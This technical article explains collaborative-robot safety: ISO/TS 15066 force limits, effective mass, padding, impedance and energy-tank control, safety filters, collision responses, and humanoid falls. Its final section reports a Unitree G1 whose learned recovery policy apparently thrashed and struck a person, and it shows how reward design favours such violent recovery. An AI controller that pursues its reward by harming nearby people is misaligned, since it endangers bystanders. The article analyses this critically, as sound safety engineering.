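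The 140 N limit is somewhat debatable because ISO/TS 15066 permits 280 N during the first half second. A robot that reliably backs off within that time could move at 0.30 m/s in the worked example. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, calculated speeds under both limits for two commercial arms and a trapped hand. For the UR10e, with about 30 kg of moving parts, the speeds were 0.26 m/s under the 280 N limit and 0.13 m/s under the 140 N limit. For the KUKA LBR iiwa, with about 20 kg, they were 0.32 and 0.16 m/s.

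Measurements suggest that even these low speeds can be too high. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms against an instrument that imitates a trapped hand. They first treated a brief blow to a trapped hand as transient contact, with the hand's ordinary mass of 0.6 kg, and calculated permitted speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. They did not test the arms at these speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the most the instrument could withstand.

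They then treated the hand as immovable and kept the limit of 280 N, which reduced the speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. If the formula were accurate, every arm would have produced about 280 N. The four arms produced 289, 316, 368 and 427 N in the middle of their working range, and between 228 and 292 N further out. The arm with the highest reading, a Techman TM5, exceeded the predicted force by half in one position and by only 4 per cent in another, at the same speed. Kirschner and colleagues advise against using the formula for this kind of contact and propose maps of forces measured at different speeds and positions. The calculation is still useful for choosing a starting speed for tests, but the designer shouldn't treat 0.15 m/s as a guarantee.

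### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at the Moscow Chess Open. The robot had just removed a piece when the boy quickly moved his own piece onto the same square, according to The Washington Times (2022). The robot reached for the new piece and closed on his finger instead. It took about 15 seconds to free him. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes four adults struggling to release him.

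The chess robot clamped the child's finger for 15 seconds, 30 times the half second for which ISO/TS 15066 allows a higher force. FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022) noted that the arm did not appear to twist severely after gripping the finger. The grip itself or the struggle to pull the finger free probably caused the fracture.

A speed limit alone would not have prevented this. The formula covers the energy a moving robot brings to a collision, but not the force its motors keep applying afterwards. The jaws of a gripper are light and can close slowly, so they bring very little energy, but they can still break a finger if the motor keeps squeezing. The designer also has to limit the gripping force and make the jaws open when they close on anything other than a chess piece. Zanella and colleagues say that standards have barely addressed sustained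 contact, and that collision measures are inadequate for it.

Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the boy had rushed the robot and should have given it time. He added that the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). The second explanation is more useful. Children move quickly at chess, so a designer should expect a small hand to reach the square while the gripper is still there.

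### The robot's mass at the point of contact

The ISO rule for the robot's mass does not account for posture or direction of motion. In the worked example, the effective mass is 12 kg whether the arm is folded or stretched out, and whichever direction it moves. Benzi and colleagues say the rule can greatly overestimate the mass, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) also describes the rule's results as conservative.

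A more exact method, which Svarny and colleagues trace to the roboticist Oussama Khatib, calculates the mass for a particular posture and direction:

effective mass = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is a vector of length one in the direction of the collision. The matrix M describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration in the current posture. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The expression in brackets is the acceleration of that point along u under a force of 1 N. Dividing the force by this acceleration gives the mass that a person would feel.

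If the arm is stretched out straight and pushed along its length, hardly any joint can turn, so the arm barely accelerates and its effective mass becomes very large. This singularity made DLR's light arm dangerous. Zanella and colleagues therefore caution that the ISO rule makes the robot needlessly slow in postures where the true effective mass is lower than the rule assumes, and permits too high a speed where it is higher.

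How much the error matters depends on what the robot hits. These are the permitted speeds in the worked example if the true effective mass is half or double the ISO estimate:

| Robot's effective mass | Chest, free to recoil | Hand, free to recoil | Hand, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 0.78 m/s | 1.38 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 12 kg (ISO rule) | 0.58 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 24 kg | 0.46 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

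A better estimate of the robot's mass barely raises the permitted speed when the hand is free, but halving the mass raises it by about 40 per cent when the hand is clamped.

Kirschner and colleagues found that a more accurate estimate of a robot arm's mass permitted a higher speed but made the force prediction worse. They tested an arm made by Franka Emika, the only one of their four for which they had a full dynamic model. For a trapped hand, the ISO rule gave a mass of 5.54 kg and a speed of 0.40 m/s, while the more accurate posture-based calculation gave 2.9 kg and 0.55 m/s. The predicted force was 280 N at both speeds. The measured forces were 289 N in the central position and 228 N further out at the lower speed, and 413 N and 347 N at the higher speed.

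Svarny and colleagues found a discrepancy in the same direction. They estimated the arm's effective mass in each collision by dividing the impulse (the force summed over time until it peaked) by the robot's speed. For the UR10e, this estimate was as high as 60 kg at low speeds, while the calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suggest that the arm's dynamics and its controller also affect the force. A likely reason is that the motors keep driving the arm forward until it detects the collision, whereas the model treats the arm as a coasting mass.

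So the excess in the ISO estimate may compensate for something the model leaves out. A designer who removes that excess should measure the resulting forces before letting anyone near the robot.

### Contact area

A small contact area lowers the permitted speed because the pressure limit then caps the force. A bolt head touching 0.5 cm² of the breastbone may exert only 120 N in a brief impact, so the permitted speed in the worked example falls from 0.58 to 0.25 m/s. With a contact area of 0.1 cm², it falls to 0.05 m/s.

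Zanella and colleagues say that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the speed. At the breastbone, this holds only up to about 1.2 cm². Above that, the force limit determines the permitted speed, so going from 1 to 2 cm² raises it only from 0.50 to 0.58 m/s. Rounding off a bolt head is therefore worthwhile, but widening an already broad surface does not justify a higher speed under ISO/TS 15066.

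### Not knowing what the robot will hit

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows which part of the body the robot could hit. In practice the robot may be unable to detect this, and then the strictest limit has to apply everywhere. This is usually the limit for the face, 65 N, which ISO does not raise for brief impacts. With the face's mass of 4.4 kg and stiffness of 75 N/mm, the robot in the worked example would have to slow down from 0.58 to 0.13 m/s, or to 0.07 m/s if it could trap the head.

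Zanella and colleagues calculated how much each of these assumptions affects the permitted speed of a Franka Emika Panda arm without a tool. They divided its workspace into a grid with 5 cm spacing, kept the end of the arm pointing downwards, and calculated the effective mass at each grid point in 20 directions. Their reference speed is the average for a person who can recoil, using the posture-based mass. The other columns give the permitted speed as a percentage of that reference.

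| Body region | Reference speed | Free, ISO mass | Clamped, posture-based mass | Clamped, ISO mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 85% | 47% |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 49% | 27% |
| Abdomen | 1.74 m/s | 57% | 49% | 27% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 m/s | 78% | 37% | 20% |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 26% | 14% |

The possibility of clamping lowers the permitted speed most at the hands, because a clamped hand loses the advantage of being light. On the trunk, the choice of mass affects the permitted speed almost as much as clamping does.

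The reference speed for the hand is too high. The table implies 1.99 m/s for a free hand, but the formula gives 1.39 m/s with ISO's force limit of 280 N and mass of 5.5 kg. The chest figure is also about 10 per cent too high. The percentages are more reliable because they compare speeds calculated from the same set of force limits.

If the robot cannot tell which body part it might hit, the face limit reduces the permitted speed to 0.15 m/s for a person who can recoil and 0.10 m/s for one who cannot, both calculated with the ISO mass. These speeds are about 10 and 6 per cent of the reference speed for the chest. Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot able to recognise a less sensitive body part and rule out clamping could move more than ten times as fast as one that always assumes the worst case.

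That is a calculated upper bound on the benefit, and it would be hard to achieve. Part of the gain comes from the posture-based mass, which led to excessive forces in the tests by Kirschner and colleagues. The rest depends on a vision system that never mistakes a face for a forearm, and on a person who doesn't bend down at the wrong moment. Zanella and colleagues acknowledge that most industrial installations have no such system, partly because the technology is immature and smaller firms prefer simpler solutions. Without one, the realistic choice is to arrange the workplace so that the arm cannot reach anyone's head or trap a hand, and to apply the limits to the body parts it can still reach.

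### Looking up the injury instead of calculating the force

In *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, Sami Haddadin and colleagues (2012) directly measured what injury an object of a given mass, speed and shape causes, rather than trying to predict the force.

In drop tests, the researchers let weights with differently shaped ends fall onto pig tissue. They graded the damage with a medical classification of injuries, then plotted mass against speed for each shape. Each curve shows the highest speed at which an object of that shape and a given mass can hit the tissue without reaching a chosen level of injury. This speed is lower for heavier objects.

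Software called a motion supervisor uses these curves while the robot is moving. The designer specifies beforehand which points on the robot could hit someone, such as a corner of the gripper, and what shape each one has. The supervisor repeatedly calculates the effective mass at each point from the arm's posture and direction of travel. It then looks up the highest safe speed on the curve for that shape and slows the robot if the commanded speed is higher. The permitted speed therefore changes as the arm moves, and is lower when the effective mass is higher.

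For each part of the body, the force formula needs a mass, a stiffness and a limit for force or pressure, and ISO has published these for adults. The supervisor needs none of them, but it requires a new series of tests for every combination of shape and tissue. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* used 1,080 pendulum impacts to cover three shapes and one body part. Researchers can't run such tests on living people, so the accuracy of the curves depends on how closely pig tissue resembles human tissue.

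Kirschner and colleagues favour describing the hazard through the robot's own properties, as Haddadin's group did, because force and pressure also depend on the person and are difficult to predict. Haddadin co-wrote their paper, so this is not an independent endorsement, but the gap between 280 and 427 N in their tests supports the argument. The supervisor can also mispredict a collision, because it relies on the posture-based mass and treats a motor-driven arm as equivalent to a falling weight. If an arm strikes as though it were five times heavier than calculated, as Svarny and colleagues found in some collisions, the supervisor will look up the wrong point on the curve.

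For blunt surfaces, the force formula is usually more cautious than a curve based on visible damage. The formula limits contact to about the level where pain or minor injury begins, while the curve can permit a blow that hurts a lot but leaves no mark.

With a sharp tool, by contrast, the thresholds from the pig feet give lower speeds than the force formula. Suppose the arm in the worked example has an effective mass of 6 kg in its current posture and approaches a free hand. For blunt contact, the force formula permits 1.38 m/s. For a perpendicular impact, the pig-feet thresholds are below about 1.34 J for a right-angled wedge and 0.39 J for an unsmoothed edge, which correspond to speeds below 0.67 and 0.36 m/s.

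The designer could try to get a similar answer from ISO's pressure limits. If the edge touched 0.1 cm² of the hand, the limits would permit between 0.19 and 0.30 m/s, depending on the part of the hand. If it touched 0.05 cm², the permitted speeds would be half as high. Nobody knows the contact area in advance, because it changes as the edge sinks in or slides, and ISO/TS 15066 does not cover sharp contact. An injury test removes the need to guess the area, if the researchers use the same edge the robot will carry.

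## Mechanics and control that keep a robot within its limit

The permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and the stiffness of the contact, so a designer can raise it by changing the machine. Control software can then keep the robot below that speed, limit how hard it presses during contact, and move it away afterwards. A measure that works before or after a collision may have no effect during the impact.

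### Light links, padding and springs

The simplest way to lower an arm's effective mass is to make its outer links light. Motors are heavy, so some designers mount them near the base and pull the joints with cables, which is called a tendon drive. The cables stretch, rub and wear, so the hand is no longer exactly where the motors' position sensors indicate. Thin links also bend under load, which limits how much the arm can carry.

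An arm with more joints than its task needs can also change posture to reduce its effective mass in the direction of a likely collision, as Zanella and colleagues describe. It can do this without moving its hand, just as a person can swing an elbow in or out while holding a door handle.

Padding makes the contact softer. Suppose the 12 kg arm from the earlier examples has a pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm and traps a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The pad and the hand compress together, so their combined stiffness is 25 × 75 ÷ (25 + 75), or about 19 N/mm, a quarter of the hand's. The peak force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so it halves. At 0.15 m/s it falls from 142 to 71 N, and the pad compresses by almost 3 mm. A thinner pad would go flat before the force peaked and stop helping. Padding needs no sensors or power, but it can't cover a tool's cutting edge, and it makes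 a gripper hold small parts less precisely.

An elastic joint has a spring between the motor and the link. Gears make a motor much harder to push from outside because they multiply its rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio, or by 10,000 for a ratio of 100 to 1. The spring lets the link move briefly without the rotor, so the rotor adds little to the force in the first instant of an impact. A variable-stiffness joint has a mechanism that stiffens the spring for precise work and softens it for fast movements, but this adds weight and complexity.

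Springs make an arm less precise. If the arm's stiffness at the hand is 2,000 N/m, a 2 kg workpiece makes it sag by about 1 cm, which hardly matters for handing over a towel but is far too much for fitting a bearing. Springs also store energy. The same spring stretched by 10 cm holds 10 J, enough to throw a 2 kg link forward at about 3 m/s if suddenly released.

Soft robots, whose bodies deform throughout, take this approach furthest. Softness can reduce the force and pressure of a collision even when the sensors and software fail. But Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot that looks compliant can still cause harm through its speed, its inertia or the elastic energy in its body. A soft body may also recoil, so the surface touching the person doesn't always move as the controller commanded.

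### Speed and separation monitoring

None of this hardware prevents a collision. Speed and separation monitoring does so by stopping the robot before a person can reach it. The necessary distance allows for how far each of them could travel before the robot comes to rest:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + margin

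The reaction time is the delay before braking starts, and the margin allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. Designers commonly assume a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, a fast walk.

Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. A person approaching it could cover 0.64 m in that time. The robot covers 0.10 m before it starts braking and 0.15 m while braking. With a margin of 0.20 m, the required separation is 1.09 m. At half the speed and with equally hard braking, it falls to 0.69 m, mostly because the person has less time to approach.

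People working with a robot usually need to be within a metre of it, so a rule that stops the robot when they come close can severely reduce its productivity. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its programmed path the arm would have completed under different safety rules, compared with an arm that ignored the person. An arm that stopped whenever any part of the body came within 1.17 m of its base completed 6.8 per cent. An arm limited to a constant 0.25 m/s, with no separation rule, completed 38.5 per cent.

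The arm completed considerably more, 59.2 per cent, when the system tracked the person continuously, repeatedly calculated where they could be by the time the arm stopped, and braked at the last safe moment. In a live trial it completed 55.9 per cent, close to the simulated figure even though the people recorded for the simulation had no moving robot to avoid. The arm still stood idle for much of the time, and separation monitoring is no use for tasks that require touch.

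### Impedance control

Once a robot is touching someone, the controller largely determines how hard it presses. Unlike an ordinary position controller, impedance control makes the arm respond like a spring and damper of chosen stiffness. In one direction, and leaving out the terms that compensate for the arm's own weight and inertia, the law is

F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

F is the force that the controller commands the motors to produce at the hand. The stiffness K multiplies the distance between the target position and the actual one, and the damping D multiplies the difference in speed. If the arm and its target are both still, the damping term is zero and the pressing force is K times the distance. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a target 10 cm beyond a person's skin gives 500 × 0.1, or 50 N.

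| Stiffness | Force at 2 cm error | Force at 10 cm error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 4 N | 20 N |
| 500 N/m | 10 N | 50 N |
| 2,000 N/m | 40 N | 200 N |

A soft setting alone does not limit the force. If the arm is resting against a hand and its target position keeps moving forward at 0.1 m/s, a stiffness of 500 N/m makes the force rise by 50 N every second, and it passes ISO's limit of 140 N after 2.8 seconds. The designer also has to cap the position error, for instance by stopping the target once it is a few centimetres ahead of the arm.

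Low stiffness makes the robot less accurate, whether it comes from software or a mechanical spring. At 500 N/m, an unexpected load of 20 N moves the hand by 4 cm. But software can change the stiffness in an instant, so a robot can be stiff while placing a part and soft while reaching past somebody.

### The first milliseconds of an impact

Low controller stiffness does little to reduce the force of the initial impact. If the 12 kg arm, without padding, traps a hand at 0.15 m/s, the two-mass spring model gives a peak force of 142 N after about 20 milliseconds. By then the controller's target position is only about 1 mm ahead of the arm, so the spring term of the control law adds about 0.5 N at a stiffness of 500 N/m and about 5 N at 5,000 N/m. The damping term can add more, but even if the motors stopped producing torque on contact, the arm's inertia would still deliver the 142 N. If the hand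 is free to move, the force peaks sooner, after about 4 milliseconds.

*Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, concludes that a control system cannot actively reduce the force during this phase. The robot's speed and effective mass determine the peak, unless thick padding slows the impact down. In the example, the 25 N/mm pad halves the force and doubles the time to the peak. The published measurements do not all agree, and the paper cites some experiments in which the robot's reaction clearly changed the peak. A designer should still set the speed as though the software will respond too late.

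The later phase is slower and often more dangerous, and it is the phase in which control can help. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries, and especially deaths, result from the work the robot does on the body after the first impact.

### Limits on energy and power

A robot arm pressing on a person with low force can still lunge when the person moves away. If an impedance-controlled arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m is pressing against someone 10 cm short of its target, it behaves like a stretched spring holding 2.5 J. If the person suddenly steps aside, the arm accelerates towards its target and could reach 1.3 m/s, assuming an effective mass of 3 kg and no damping.

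Designers can bound this energy by lowering the stiffness as the error grows. Another method is an energy tank, a variable in the control software that tracks how much more energy the controller may put into the robot. The designer sets it to, say, 1 J, and the software subtracts whatever energy the controller uses to drive the robot. When the tank reaches zero, the controller can add no more. With this 1 J limit, an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg that starts from rest cannot exceed 1 m/s under its own power.

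It is difficult to choose how much energy the tank should start with, because the robot stops partway through its task if there is too little and the tank has no effect if there is too much. Many designs also return the energy removed by damping to the tank so that the robot can keep working. Zanella and colleagues point out that, because of this returned energy, the designer can't simply fill the tank to the safe limit at the start.

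Some designers make the limit stricter than it needs to be. According to Zanella and colleagues, the energy tank that Benzi and colleagues designed can switch limits to suit the nearest body part, but it keeps the robot's entire kinetic energy below what the tissue can absorb. For a hand, ISO's brief-impact limit corresponds to about 0.52 J, which restricts the 12 kg arm to 0.30 m/s. That is the speed limit for a trapped hand, but the tank applies it even when the hand is free and the force formula permits 1.35 m/s.

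How fast the energy arrives also matters. One joule delivered over a second is a gentle 1 W push, but the same joule delivered in a hundredth of a second is a 100 W jolt. Designers can limit power by increasing the damping or by adding a "valve" that restricts how fast energy may leave the tank. Enforcing the energy and power limits together is difficult. Zanella and colleagues describe one recent design that can strictly cap either energy or power at a given moment, but not both, which makes it hard to check against ISO/TS 15066.

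A safety filter is a layer that changes a commanded motion as little as possible to keep it within a safety limit. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For kinetic energy, a suitable function is

h = E_max − ½mv²

The filter permits only commands for which h falls no faster than α × h, where α is a constant the designer picks. Suppose the limit is 0.5 J and α is 10 per second. At 0.4 J, h is 0.1 J, so the robot's energy may rise by at most 1 J per second. At 0.5 J it may not rise at all. The robot therefore approaches the limit gradually. The filter does not change commands that already satisfy the condition.

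### Why a passive robot can still be dangerous

Roboticists often prove that a controller is passive, meaning that it cannot create an unbounded amount of energy. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, however stiff or soft, even if its controller has no model of that object. A robot whose controller is not passive may start to shake when it touches something hard.

Passivity doesn't limit how much energy is available at the start. A drawn crossbow is passive, since it releases only the energy someone put into it. A robot with 1,000 J in its tank passes the mathematical test for passivity, even though that is enough to drive the 12 kg arm at nearly 13 m/s. Zanella and colleagues say that an overfilled tank becomes little more than a trick for proving passivity. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend using compliant, passive control for normal behaviour and adding explicit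 limits on force or injury where necessary.

### Detecting a collision

Many arms can detect contact without touch-sensitive skin. Software uses a model of the arm to calculate the torque each joint should need for its current motion and load, while sensors measure the actual torque. The difference, called the residual, should be close to zero when nothing is touching the arm. If somebody pushes on the forearm with 20 N, half a metre from the elbow's axis, the elbow's residual rises to 10 newton metres (Nm).

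The pattern of residuals also helps locate the contact. A push on the forearm affects the elbow and shoulder but not the wrist, because the wrist joints lie beyond it. Some contacts are very hard to detect with this method. A push aimed straight at a joint's axis produces no torque there, and one close to the base has so little leverage that its torque may be indistinguishable from noise.

The detection threshold has to exceed the errors in the model. If the gripper picks up an object 1 kg heavier than the software expects, the arm registers a steady downward push of about 10 N. In tests with an arm made by Franka Emika, Vorndamme and colleagues set the thresholds at 10 N for force and 3 Nm for torque to avoid false alarms. The arm was moving at about 0.23 m/s, so the force on a rigidly supported hand would reach 10 N in less than a millisecond. Braking takes longer, and the simple reaction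 scheme that Thumm and colleagues used responded within 100 milliseconds, long after the first peak in the examples above.

A robot can misjudge whether a contact is accidental or intended. A common approach is to measure how fast the force rises, because a collision produces a sharp spike while a guiding hand pushes gradually. However, the force also rises gradually when a robot arm slowly squeezes someone against a wall, so this method misses a dangerous kind of accident. The robot can also consider its task, since a push is more likely to be deliberate during a handover than while the robot is stacking boxes alone. Sensors in the robot's skin can help by showing the shape of the contact.

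Vorndamme and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the type of collision and the person's intention, either from the design of the workplace or from a separate recognition system. They also note that a collision is hard to distinguish with joint sensors from the forces of the task itself, such as those from drilling.

### Stopping, yielding and retreating

Stopping is the only collision response that the industrial standards prescribe. It suits a collision in open space, because a worker hit on the shoulder can step back, and the arm is still on its planned path when work resumes.

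If a robot arm has caught a person's hand against a table, stopping can be the wrong response. Suppose the brakes lock after the arm has compressed the hand by 2 mm. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the hand still bears 150 N, which is more than the ISO limit for sustained pressing. The person cannot push the arm away because its joints are locked, so the hand stays pinned until someone releases the brakes.

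A yielding robot would switch to zero-gravity mode, in which the motors support the arm's weight but no longer hold its position, so she could lift the arm off with her other hand. A retreating robot would move away by itself in the direction of the contact force. That may release her hand sooner, but the arm could hit a colleague standing behind it.

Vorndamme and colleagues compared ten ways for the Franka arm to respond to a collision, using an instrument that imitates a human hand. They also made the arm bump into an obstacle above it to see whether its reaction would drive it down onto a hand below. They wanted the arm to travel no further than 10 cm and no faster than 0.25 m/s after a collision.

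Four of the ten responses broke these limits. In one, the arm moved in proportion to the force it detected and sped up so much that it exceeded its own mechanical limits and shut down before it reached the hand below. Two of the retreating responses were slightly too fast. Stopping and zero-gravity mode performed best overall, although stopping risked clamping.

The best response also depends on the load. A fully yielding arm may tip over an open container of screws, whereas a mixed response, in which the gripper moves freely but keeps its orientation, held the container nearly level. Zero-gravity mode also requires a correct estimate of the load's weight. If the software underestimates it by 2 kg, the arm sinks onto the trapped hand with a force of about 20 N. A legged robot has even fewer options, because it may fall if it stops.

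These tests took place at a few fixed positions, and Vorndamme and colleagues chose some of the limits from experience because no injury data existed. The tests support the modest conclusion that the designer should select the response for each situation in advance and measure it in that situation. Vorndamme and colleagues say that safety standards do not yet allow a learned system to select the response, because nobody can guarantee what it would do.

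### Safety filters for learned controllers

A controller trained by trial and error can learn to be gentle. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick a small object from a person's open palm. When they rewarded it only for reaching the object, it pressed on the hand with more than 50 N in 52 per cent of attempts. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13 per cent, and also rewarding smooth movement and slowing down near the hand reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The final controller succeeded in about 87 per cent of attempts, compared with 56 and 33 per cent for two established methods of training under safety constraints.

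Even 0.2 per cent is one hard press in every 500 attempts, so Mulkana and colleagues added a safety filter on the real robot, a small UR3e arm. The filter caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 J by scaling down any command that is too fast. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the robot's own force sensor never recorded more than 10 N.

Mulkana and colleagues also say the filter guarantees a force below 50 N, but that doesn't follow from its energy cap. The force from a given amount of energy depends on how stiff the contact is and whether the hand can move, and they specify neither. They assume an effective mass of 0.93 kg, which makes the energy cap equivalent to a speed of 0.80 m/s. With ISO's stiffness for the hand, the force formula predicts about 130 N on a free hand and 210 N on a trapped one. Keeping the force below 50 N would require a cap of about 0.04 J for a free hand and 0.02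 J for a trapped one. The assumed mass also looks low, since the arm alone weighs about 11 kg.

The 10 N result is encouraging evidence about the trained controller, which evidently slowed down well before contact. It is only weak evidence about the filter, because a collision at the filter's speed limit should have produced much more force. The filter does guarantee a maximum commanded speed, whatever the trained controller outputs.

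Thumm and colleagues offer a more complete guarantee. In every control cycle, their filter plans the next short movement followed by an emergency stop. It calculates everywhere the person's body could reach in that time and checks whether the robot could touch the person. If contact is possible, the filter checks whether the person could be trapped and applies the corresponding energy limit. The robot makes the movement only if the whole plan passes. Otherwise, it carries out the last emergency stop that passed, so it always has a safe way to halt.

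In the same simulated tasks as before, the arm completed 92.6 per cent of its path with a blunt tool when the filter distinguished free from trapped contact, compared with 82.3 per cent when the filter treated every contact as a possible trap.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The sensors locate the person with a known maximum error and delay.
- No part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s.
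- The arm follows its planned path within a known error.
- The software has a map of every surface against which the robot could trap someone.
- The person does not move into the robot in a way that makes the collision worse.

People can violate the second and last of these while acting reasonably. A worker who grabs at a falling screwdriver may move her hand straight into the robot's arm at more than 1.6 m/s. The first no longer holds if a box hides her hand from the camera and the system doesn't detect this.

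Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a force-measuring instrument with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the arm slows down enough when the filter receives correct information. The experiments did not test the tracking, because the researchers entered the position of the simulated body part by hand.

Pagliarani and colleagues add that such a guarantee also requires the computer to finish its calculations in time and motors strong enough to make the correction. They advise building safety into the learned controller as well, because a filter that constantly has to override it may brake abruptly or find no safe command. The drop from 52 to 0.2 per cent in the handover simulations, before any filter was applied, shows how much training can contribute.

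The proof also assumes that the energy limits are right, because it shows only that the robot stays below the limits the designer enters. For a free hand, Thumm and colleagues used 0.375 J for an unsmoothed edge, 0.9 J for a metal sheet and 2.0 J for a wedge. The sheet and wedge limits look too high, because they exceed the perpendicular-impact thresholds from the pig-foot tests by Kirschner and colleagues. Correcting them would lower the permitted speed by about a fifth.

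## Robots that balance on legs: falls, kicks and emergency stops

Thumm and colleagues' safety filter always keeps an emergency stop available, because an arm bolted to a bench can't swing into anyone once it has stopped. Humanoid robots lack such a simple fallback. If a humanoid's motors lose power while it is standing, its knees buckle and it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

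### Why cutting the power is unsafe

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something fails. For a robot arm, this usually means motors off and brakes on. A humanoid stays upright only by correcting its balance many times a second. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, calls this "actively controlled stability" and applies the term to any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

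Brakes on the joints only partly solve the problem. With its joints locked, a humanoid stays up only while its centre of mass is above its feet. Suppose a robot 1.3 m tall has feet 20 cm long, with its centre of mass over the middle of them. If the joints lock while it is moving forward at more than about 0.45 m/s, a slow walk, it topples over its toes.

Machinery has three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 is the natural choice for a humanoid because the robot can crouch or sit down before the power goes off, so it has less far to fall.

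People press emergency stops when something has already gone wrong. A controlled crouch needs a working battery, working leg motors and a controller that can detect which way is down, and any of these may have failed. The designer therefore needs a backup method that depends on fewer working parts. Connecting a motor's terminals together makes it resist turning even without power, so the legs fold slowly instead of collapsing. The robot may still tip over on the way down, but it should land more gently.

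A designer can also let the arms be stopped separately from the legs. If an arm starts swinging wildly while the legs are working properly, cutting power to the arm alone removes the danger without causing a fall. The limp arm shifts the robot's centre of mass, so the balance controller must be able to compensate.

### The energy of a fall

A falling robot releases an energy of

E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the distance its centre of mass drops. Take a 35 kg robot that is 1.3 m tall, about the size of the Unitree G1, a humanoid made in China. If its centre of mass is 0.65 m above the floor when it stands and 0.10 m when it lies flat, the drop is 0.55 m and the energy is about 190 J. A 70 kg robot, 1.7 m tall, drops its centre of mass by about 0.75 m and releases 515 J.

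In the earlier example, a 12 kg arm moving at 0.58 m/s, the speed permitted for contact with a chest that is free to move, had 2 J of kinetic energy. The smaller humanoid's fall releases more than 90 times as much energy, and the larger one's about 250 times.

That comparison exaggerates the danger to someone standing nearby, because the floor absorbs much of the energy of a complete fall. A bystander is more likely to be hit partway down. Treating the robot as a uniform rod that pivots at its feet gives an estimate of that blow. The top of the rod moves at √(6gh), where h is how far the centre of mass has dropped, and has an effective mass of a third of the robot's total mass.

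| | 35 kg robot | 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass at the top | 12 kg | 23 kg |
| Energy after tipping 30° | 30 J | 78 J |
| Speed of the top at 30° | 2.3 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Energy of the complete fall | 190 J | 515 J |
| Speed of the top at the floor | 5.7 m/s | 6.6 m/s |

The smaller robot therefore hits with about the same effective mass as the 12 kg arm, but it passes the arm's speed limit for moving towards a chest, 0.58 m/s, before it has tipped 8°. At 30° it is moving four times that fast, and its head is about 1.1 m above the floor, level with an adult's abdomen or a small child's face.

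A real humanoid bends at the knees and waist, so these figures are rough, but they still show that power and force limiting can't make a fall safe. A fall is worse for someone lying or crouching under the robot, because it clamps them against the floor and its weight stays on them. A 70 kg robot presses with nearly 700 N, five times ISO's limit for sustained force on the chest, though its limbs and the floor may carry part of that.

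A rigid 1.3 m robot that loses power while leaning 5° reaches the floor in about a second. A healthy adult who notices the fall at once may be able to step clear, but a patient in a wheelchair probably can't.

### Two kicks and a broken fall

In February 2026, Futurism described footage of a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man, apparently its operator, tried to grab it. As the robot hit the ground, it thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose, which was bleeding later in the video.

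The video shows the fall, the thrashing and the blood. The cause is less certain. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, wrote that Unitree had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. He also suggested that the man's nose might be fractured. Chen gave no evidence from inside Unitree, and as a competitor's employee he is hardly neutral. But his explanation is plausible. Futurism notes that in other videos, falling G1 robots often, though not always, thrash in the same way.

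The fault Chen describes is easy to create by accident. Engineers usually train a recovery policy, the learned controller that gets a robot back on its feet, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulated robot tries random movements, and the software strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. Suppose a trial lasts ten seconds and the robot earns one point for each second it is upright. A violent scramble that takes one second earns nine points, while a careful movement that takes four seconds earns six. If the simulation has no people in it, nothing offsets the violent method's higher score, so training selects it.

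Adding a penalty for hitting someone helps only if the penalty is large enough and collisions happen often enough in training. If the scramble hits a simulated bystander once in ten trials and loses 20 points each time, its average score drops by two points. It still scores higher, seven points to six. The engineers could raise the penalty, but a fixed cap on limb speed during recovery would be easier to check because it doesn't depend on how training turned out.

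A simpler remedy is to cut the power once the robot is on the floor, which is safe again because it has almost nowhere left to fall. A humanoid that has fallen near people should go limp and stand up only after an operator has checked that the space is clear, even though this causes an embarrassing pause in the show.

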